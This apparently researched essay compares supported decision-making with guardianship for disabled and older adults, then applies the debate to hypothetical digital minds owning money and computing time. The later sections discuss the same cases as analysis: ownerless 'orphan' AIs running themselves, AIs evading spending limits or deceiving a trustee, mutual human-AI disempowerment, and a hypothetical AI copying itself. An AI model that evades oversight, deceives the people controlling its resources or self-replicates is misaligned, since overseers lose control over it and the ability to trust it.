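Largent and Peterson point out that much of the writing on supported decision-making concerns people whose impairments are fairly stable, such as young adults with intellectual disabilities. Dementia gets worse, so an arrangement that works well now may not work months later. Older people may also have fewer possible supporters. The Minnesota Department of Human Services analysed census data and found that more than half of the state's older residents who reported cognitive difficulties lived alone.

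A newer South Australian project worked with people who already had guardians. According to the state's Office of the Public Advocate's *Supported decision making pilot project*, it aimed to record their wishes better and give them more say while keeping them safe, and was extended to June 2024 because of the pandemic. Projects like this can reach people who would never volunteer for a support agreement. But because the guardian keeps the power to decide, they test only whether support improves guardianship and not whether support can replace it.

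### Does support prevent exploitation?

Disability Rights Texas' *Research on Supported Decision Making* claims that support reduces the risk of abuse because people have a team of supporters. Supporters can check on one another, but they might also trust each other and never look at the person's bank statements.

None of the pilots described above compared exploitation, wellbeing or the quality of decisions between people who had support and similar people under guardianship. Most were also far too small to do so. If supporters exploited one person in 20, a trial with 26 people would still have about a one in four chance of including no victims, so finding none would not be strong evidence that exploitation is rare.

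A comparison needs many more people. Researchers would need about 435 people in each group to detect a fall in exploitation from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, assuming the usual 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that does not exist and 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. They would also need a way to discover exploitation that victims did not report.

A much larger study examined the 989 registered representation agreements from British Columbia. The Queensland Office of the Public Advocate reports that 84 per cent of the agreements named more than one person, and that people chose friends as often as relatives. More than half appointed a monitor. Some may have done so only because British Columbia's law requires one for agreements about money, which weakens the researchers' interpretation that people valued the safeguard. The study also covered only what people had written in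 their agreements, not how their representatives behaved afterwards.

Bigby (2019) noted that Canada and Sweden had adopted support early but had produced little evidence about how it worked or what it achieved. In Sweden, about 30,000 people were under guardianship in 1976, when courts gained the option of appointing a good man. By 1985 the number had fallen to 17,000, and the Queensland office credits the new option. This suggests that courts will use a less restrictive measure if they have one. But a good man is a representative, so many people may have moved from one kind of decision-maker to another, and the figures do not show how they fared.

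Researchers understand the process of support better than they did in 2013. They have found that support depends on how well the supporter knows the person, what is at stake, and whether supporters notice how their own values affect their advice. An anxious father, for instance, may describe the risks of a flat in detail and mention its advantages only briefly. These studies partly answer the complaint of Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell, because they show how a supporter can end up steering a decision, but they do not show how often it happens.

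The quality of a decision is harder to measure than exploitation, because people disagree about what a good decision is. The Minnesota review distinguishes between judging the process and judging the outcome. To judge the process, researchers could check whether Ruth, the woman who was offered a flat near her friend, understood the rent and said what she wanted without pressure. To judge the outcome, they could ask whether her decision reflected her will, or whether she was happier a year later. She might decide freely, with excellent support, and still regret the move. The Committee would not consider that a failure of support, since people have the right to make mistakes, but a judge considering guardianship might disagree.

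### The case for guardianship is no better tested

The evidence that guardianship protects people is also poor, so it would be unfair to demand controlled trials of support while assuming that guardianship works. In many places, nobody has counted the people under guardianship. One estimate put the number in Minnesota at about 35,000 in May 2024, but the Minnesota Department of Human Services could not tell whether this included only people under guardianship at that time or every case registered since 2013.

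Courts do not always check that a guardian is necessary. Minnesota's legislative auditor surveyed judicial officers who handle guardianship cases. Only 77 per cent said they always confirm that the person is incapacitated before appointing a guardian, and 64 per cent said they always confirm that less restrictive measures would not work. State law requires both. The officers were describing their own practice, so the true figures may be lower.

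Having a guardian does not guarantee safety either. Rice County, one of the Minnesota grant recipients, set up its guardianship service in 2010 after a local professional guardian had mishandled cases and financially exploited people. But individual cases, whether of a dishonest guardian or a pilot's happiest participant, do not prove that guardianship fails or that support works.

Before-and-after comparisons could make guardianship look more effective than it is, because families and hospitals often apply for it in a crisis, when the person's situation might have improved anyway. Suppose a man comes home from hospital with unpaid bills and an empty fridge, and a court gives him a guardian. A year later his bills are paid and he is eating properly. The guardian may have achieved this, but so might a care worker who visits twice a week, or the man may simply have recovered. Guardians can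 consent to services, but they don't have to provide them, and they can't provide services that don't exist.

Critics of guardianship also rely on limited evidence. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell, cited by the Queensland Office of the Public Advocate, suggested that guardianship may harm people's physical and mental health by reducing their sense of control. Other research has found that people with more self-determination tend to have greater wellbeing. But people with milder disabilities may have both more control over their lives and better health, so the association does not prove that guardianship harms health.

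Courts rarely end guardianships, but the low number of terminations is a poor measure of how many people could manage without a guardian. According to the Minnesota Department of Human Services, courts sometimes refuse to restore a person's rights even when the guardian thinks the powers are unnecessary.

### Drawing lots for the offer of support

Researchers could choose at random who is offered support, though they could not ethically choose at random who loses legal capacity. Whenever somebody asked a court to place an adult under guardianship, that adult would have a one in two chance of being offered a trained facilitator and help finding a supporter. The judge would then decide the case as usual.

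Researchers would compare everyone offered support, including those who refused it and those for whom nobody could find a supporter, with everyone not offered it. Because the offer would be made at random, both groups should include similar numbers of people with serious impairments, with reliable relatives, and with relatives who might exploit them. This would largely solve the selection problem. However, the trial would test a policy of offering support before guardianship, not the Committee's policy of abolishing guardianship, because judges could still appoint guardians in both groups.

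Lutheran Social Services, another of the Minnesota organisations, identified 160 people under its guardianship who might want to regain some of their rights. It developed a programme of 12 meetings in which people set goals, review their progress and build a network of supporters. An organisation that cannot start with everyone at once could also draw lots to decide who goes first, then compare them with those still waiting. With 160 people, it might learn whether the meetings lead to more restored rights or greater satisfaction.

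A study of exploitation would need to be much larger, with 435 people in each group, or 870 in total, and more if many people turned the offer down. Minnesota's five organisations together worked directly with 567 people in 15 months, so several states would probably have to combine their cases.

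## Could digital minds keep control of their resources with support?

Some writers expect that AI systems may one day have interests of their own and money to pursue them. Such systems are often called digital minds, a term for any software-based mind whose interests might matter morally. If a digital mind had savings, someone would have to decide whether it could spend them itself or a human should control them on its behalf. Guardianship law deals with a similar choice for adults. But an adult under guardianship still owns her house, whereas the law generally does not allow an AI system to own anything.

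### Objects with owners

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) states that AI systems are classed as objects wherever their legal status has been decided. An object has no rights or duties, so when it causes harm, courts look for a person who is responsible.

Some American states want to make sure this doesn't change. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah have enacted laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) describes a bill that would declare AI "nonsentient" and bar it from owning property or managing a company. The sponsors seem to worry mainly about liability. According to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill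 wants to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI and thinks AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would".

Ownership makes somebody answerable for an AI, as long as the owner can be found. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore favours a registry and clear property rights, which would identify the owner or controller responsible for each AI agent. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) proposes letting the first person to capture an AI that can't be traced to an owner keep it, and offering bounties to encourage such captures.

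That may be a good way to deal with a runaway trading program. But if the program is a digital mind, the finder gets the mind and presumably whatever money it was using. An owner has no general duty to use either for the mind's benefit.

### The guardian who disappears

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) discusses guardianship as an alternative to ownership. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately as needed, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. An owner can usually sell, alter or destroy what they own, whereas a guardian has a fiduciary duty to the AI, manages its affairs and acts as its "legal interface", the point of contact for courts and anyone who does business with it.

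One of their models is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. Alexander and colleagues disagree with this description of river laws. They argue that the legal person in such cases is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, and that the river itself remains an object. River guardians are also a poor guide to the main problem in disability law, which is conflict between what a guardian decides and what the person wants, because a river cannot express disagreement.

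Leibo and colleagues think guardianship would often fail. If an AI breaks a contract, the other party cannot sue the AI because it is not a legal person, and the guardian may avoid liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what it did. The guardian may also die, or hide behind anonymous companies. An AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running as an "orphan", with nobody responsible for it.

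They conclude that the law needs a default form of personhood for orphaned AIs, so that courts can sanction the AI directly. They cite as precedent maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. Alexander and colleagues argue that such cases only give the court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, and do not make the property responsible for anything.

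Leibo and colleagues also suggest that AI agents could be required to have registered capital or insurance to cover any damage they do. They call this a "digital peculium", after the fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that arguments from Roman slavery rely on what was useful, not on any quality of the slaves themselves. A digital peculium has the same limitation, since it would protect the AI's customers and owner but would not entitle the AI to spend the money as it liked.

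Nearly all of this concerns people who deal with the AI. A guardian who is solvent, easy to find and indifferent to what the AI wants would cause none of the failures Leibo and colleagues describe, but disabled people have complained most about this kind of guardian.

### Corporate persons and natural persons

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as corporations can, in order to protect humans. They argue that without some such change, humans and AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the threat of a fine might deter it from causing harm.

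In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a more detailed scheme, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. The A-corp could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. An act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, which the human owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could then grant narrower permissions to other AIs. This would give an AI control over property it doesn't own, whereas the widow under guardianship owns a house she cannot sell.

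Humans are natural persons in law, and a state cannot revoke a natural person's basic rights, although it can dissolve a corporation at its discretion. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask how the law should treat future AI systems that qualify as natural persons. They do not think today's language models qualify, and they do not recommend building systems that would. Under their proposal, officials could suspend such a system if it became dangerous, while preserving its data. The system would then be entitled to a hearing, a lawyer or other agent, and an appeal.

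A suspended system cannot speak for itself, so Alexander and Simon would let each system name an agent in advance, who could be a human or a specialised AI. The government would keep a database of these agents, and a review committee would appoint one for any system that had not named its own. They base this on existing arrangements for incapacitated humans. Of these proposals, this one is closest to disability law, but the agent would represent the system in its absence rather than help it decide.

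Others reject AI personhood altogether. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that giving it to the most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think human-like rights require consciousness, which current neural networks are unlikely to have because of how they are built. They also think even a conscious AI would lack the right kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because AI systems increasingly operate as swarms. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) is a little more permissive, suggesting that letting an AI spend within fixed limits may be the most that current law can reasonably offer.

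### An argument by analogy

Article 12 gives digital minds no legal claim. The Convention protects disabled people, and the Committee holds that legal capacity belongs to everyone by virtue of being human. An AI system is neither human nor disabled in the Convention's sense. Disabled people also have good reason to be wary of the comparison, because the moral status of AI systems is an open question, and others have often wrongly treated disabled people's personhood as one too.

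No published work seems to apply Article 12 to digital minds. The reasoning behind it can still be borrowed, and the following argument is an inference from the disability debate, not a position that anybody in that debate has taken:

1. If a mind has resources of its own, its control over them should not depend on how skilled it is at making decisions.
2. If it has difficulty making decisions or carrying them out, support can close the gap.
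3. So its need for help does not justify putting its resources under a trustee, and anyone who wants a trustee must give a further reason.

The first premise is well established for disabled adults, at least in the Committee's work. The UN's *General Comment No. 6 on Equality and Non-discrimination* tells states to prohibit discriminatory denials of legal capacity, whether based on status, function or outcome. But the Committee's reasons do not extend to digital minds, because they depend on being human and on equality with other adults. A digital mind could complain of unequal treatment only if it were already entitled to be treated like an adult human, which is in dispute.

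The premise therefore needs another justification, which the main theories of AI personhood do not provide. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) adapt the political philosopher John Rawls's account of a person as someone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI could have both without being sentient, meaning without any experiences that feel good or bad. Alexander and Simon list more possible criteria, including reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, and the ability to make and keep promises. Both theories make an AI's standing depend on what it can do, whereas people can inherit property without having to show that they have abilities such as keeping a promise.

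A defender of the premise could use the distinction between legal standing and legal agency. An AI would have to pass a test to gain standing, but after that it could not lose its agency for deciding badly. This position is consistent, but it would help very few of the minds that need help, because a system that passed such a demanding test would seldom have trouble understanding a contract. A simpler digital mind with real interests but poor judgment would fail the test and get neither standing nor agency.

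If legal standing depended on sentience, the simpler mind would have it. But sentience alone has not been enough to give anyone control of property. Alexander and Simon note that many states protect animals as sentient beings without treating them as persons. So the first premise is plausible only for minds that the law already accepts as persons, or that it ought to accept for a reason no one has yet argued convincingly.

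### What kind of help would a digital mind need?

Supporters of disabled adults spend much of their time explaining things. Many digital minds would not need such explanations, since the best current AI systems can already reason well and plan thoroughly, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar. Their difficulty is that AI agents, according to Xu's *The Agent Economy* (2026), have no independent legal identity, cannot hold assets and cannot receive payments directly.

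Some disabled people have a similar problem, such as the customer whose bank will deal only with her sister. But the bank is ignoring rights she already has, so a law that makes it accept her decisions solves the problem. A digital mind has no such rights, so if a human supports it by opening an account for it, the money in the account legally belongs to the human, and only their goodwill stops them from spending it on themselves.

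The second premise is therefore true only if lawmakers first give digital minds legal standing. Xu proposes to avoid this requirement by building identity and payments on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single institution controls. That might let an AI move money without a bank, but the AI still could not sue someone who took the money.

Even if both premises were true, they would rule out only the argument that a digital mind needs a trustee because it needs help. There could be other reasons for a trustee, most obviously danger to other people. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* asks whether AIs could together hold enough assets to influence markets, affect political outcomes or withhold resources from humans. The worry here is that AIs would be too good at managing money.

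A trustee appointed for that reason would be protecting everybody else, so the arrangement is not guardianship in any ordinary sense and should not be judged as such. If the danger is that a digital mind will buy huge amounts of computing power, a legal limit on such purchases would address it, and the mind could still decide what to do with the rest of its money. Alexander and Simon apply the same principle to suspending dangerous systems, because courts that balance rights look for the least restrictive measure that will work. An opponent could object that a capable system would get around a spending limit, but such a system might also deceive a trustee.

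Salib and Goldstein's argument counts against taking away an AI's property, because an AI without property has less to lose. But an AI with more property could also spend more on causing harm. Nobody has evidence about which effect would be larger, because no AI has yet held property on these terms.

### Linnet's money and computing time

Linnet is a hypothetical digital mind in a country that has given such minds legal standing. It earns its living by transcribing old shipping records for museums and has saved $200,000. It also owns 50,000 hours of computing time at a data centre, of which it needs 20,000 a year to keep running. Linnet wants to transcribe a collection of sailors' diaries that no museum will pay for. The project would use $60,000 and 30,000 hours, leaving Linnet enough computing time to run for one more year.

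Priya, an accountant who has worked with Linnet for some time, thinks this is reckless. The outcome depends on whether she is Linnet's trustee or its supporter.

| | Priya is the trustee | Priya is the supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Priya, who may have to consider what Linnet wants | Linnet, after hearing Priya's advice |
| Who signs the contracts? | Priya | Linnet, using a digital certificate |
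| Who can veto the project? | Priya | Nobody, though the data centre can decline to do business |
| Who can complain? | Linnet, or somebody appointed to enforce the trust, but usually only if Priya has breached her duties | Linnet can simply dismiss Priya, and the data centre can report her if it suspects manipulation |

As trustee, Priya could refuse to pay for the diaries and keep a reserve of computing time. A court would probably uphold this, since caution is part of a trustee's job. Linnet would keep running for longer but do work it cares about less. As supporter, she could work out how long the savings would last, look for a cheaper data centre and warn Linnet that it might have to shut down, but Linnet could still decide to pay for the diaries.

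Suppose Priya then dies. If she was the trustee, nobody can renew Linnet's computing time until a court appoints a replacement, and Linnet might stop running before then. If she was only a supporter, Linnet can keep paying its own bills while it looks for another supporter. Support would therefore avoid part of the orphan problem that Leibo and colleagues describe. It would also give anyone Linnet harmed a defendant with money, since Linnet would still have $140,000 after paying for the diaries.

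An A-corp would make the signing just as easy, but the savings would belong to a company with a human owner. Linnet could manage them only as long as the owner left it in charge.

### Wants that a company can change

Linnet's developer also sells computing time, at a higher price than the data centre. One night the developer updates Linnet, and the next morning Linnet wants to buy all its computing time from the developer. Priya explains that it could pay less elsewhere. Linnet fully understands this and still prefers the developer.

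Nobody has threatened Linnet or lied to it, so the usual signs of undue influence are missing. Those signs help detect pressure on someone who already has wishes, but the developer has changed Linnet's wishes themselves. Arbel and colleagues write that an AI's goals emerge from its training, instructions and accumulated memories in ways that no human fully controls or observes. Even a well-meaning developer might therefore change what Linnet wants by accident.

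Parents, employers and advertisers also shape what humans want, but they cannot rewrite an adult's preferences overnight, and friends can usually compare a sudden enthusiasm with decades of earlier behaviour. Priya could try the same comparison with Linnet, much as Szmukler would compare a manic man's wishes with his settled values. But the same developer also produced Linnet's earlier values, so they are no more independent of the developer than the new preference is.

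This is a better argument for a trustee than anything about Linnet's reasoning, though it justifies only a narrow power. An independent person could be given a veto over deals between Linnet and the company that trains it, but no power over the diaries. The law could also forbid developers from changing the goals of a mind they do business with.

Finding an independent supporter may be hard. Those who know Linnet best are likely to be the developer's staff, the data centre that runs it and the museums that pay it, and all of them stand to gain or lose from its decisions. Paul had a similar conflict of interest because he hoped to inherit from his mother, but Linnet's developer could also reprogram it or switch it off. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) recommends that leading AI companies appoint an officer responsible for AI welfare. Such an officer might stop a company from neglecting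 its systems, but could hardly give Linnet independent advice on whether to buy from the officer's employer. An AI supporter trained by the same developer would be no more independent.

### Three Linnets and one account

Linnet makes two copies of itself to finish the diaries sooner. Six weeks later, the three have read different diaries and no longer agree. Two want to continue, but the third now shares Priya's view and wants to save what is left. Each of them can use the certificate.

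Supported decision-making has no rule for disagreements between copies of a digital mind, because it assumes that each person has one will, however hard it is to discover. Joan's vegetarian past conflicts with her present taste for bacon, but both preferences belong to one person. Majority voting among Linnet's copies would not work well, since any copy that expected to lose could make more copies of itself. Giving control to the original would be simple, but the copies began with the same memories and may have just as good a claim to the savings.

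Arbel and colleagues similarly ask whether an AI that creates 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection is one agent or 18. They answer that the law need not decide, because owning property would settle the question. An AI that controlled an A-corp would share its powers only with AIs that had the same goals, and badly organised A-corps would run out of money. Nobody has tested this prediction, which comes from economic theory. It also explains only how a group of AIs might come to act consistently, not whether the third Linnet was treated fairly.

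Linnet could have avoided the dispute by recording, before it made the copies, which of them would control the money. Another solution would be to limit support agreements to minds that cannot divide. Alexander and Simon suggest that identity may be easier to establish for a robot whose memory and thinking are confined to its own hardware, which serves no other system and cannot be backed up. Most of today's AI systems are very different from such a robot.

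### Does Linnet want anything?

Priya has assumed throughout that Linnet really wants to transcribe the diaries when it says it does. Some researchers think such statements could be useful evidence. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions a proposal by Perez and Long to use AI systems' self-reports in assessing their moral status.

Training can make an AI more likely to produce the words "I want to transcribe the diaries" whether or not it wants anything. This is an inference from how developers train these systems, not an experimental finding about wants. Linnet's case is therefore harder than that of the woman who communicates by eye movements. Her sister and her care worker may disagree about whether she wants to move house, but neither doubts that she has feelings about it. Linnet may have no wants on which to base a best interpretation.

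Priya could look for better evidence by asking the question in several ways, questioning the copies separately, and seeing whether Linnet would give up paid work to finish the diaries. Consistent results would suggest that Linnet has a stable goal. They would not show that the goal matters morally, since a chess program also pursues checkmate consistently and nobody thinks it needs a supporter.

Leibo and colleagues would say the useful question is whether it helps to treat the AI as if it had goals. Treating it that way is probably enough for the data centre, which only needs to predict whether Linnet will pay, but not for Priya, whose job makes sense only if Linnet has a will for her to support. If Linnet has none, a support agreement would give legal force to whatever the last person to train or instruct the system had put into it.
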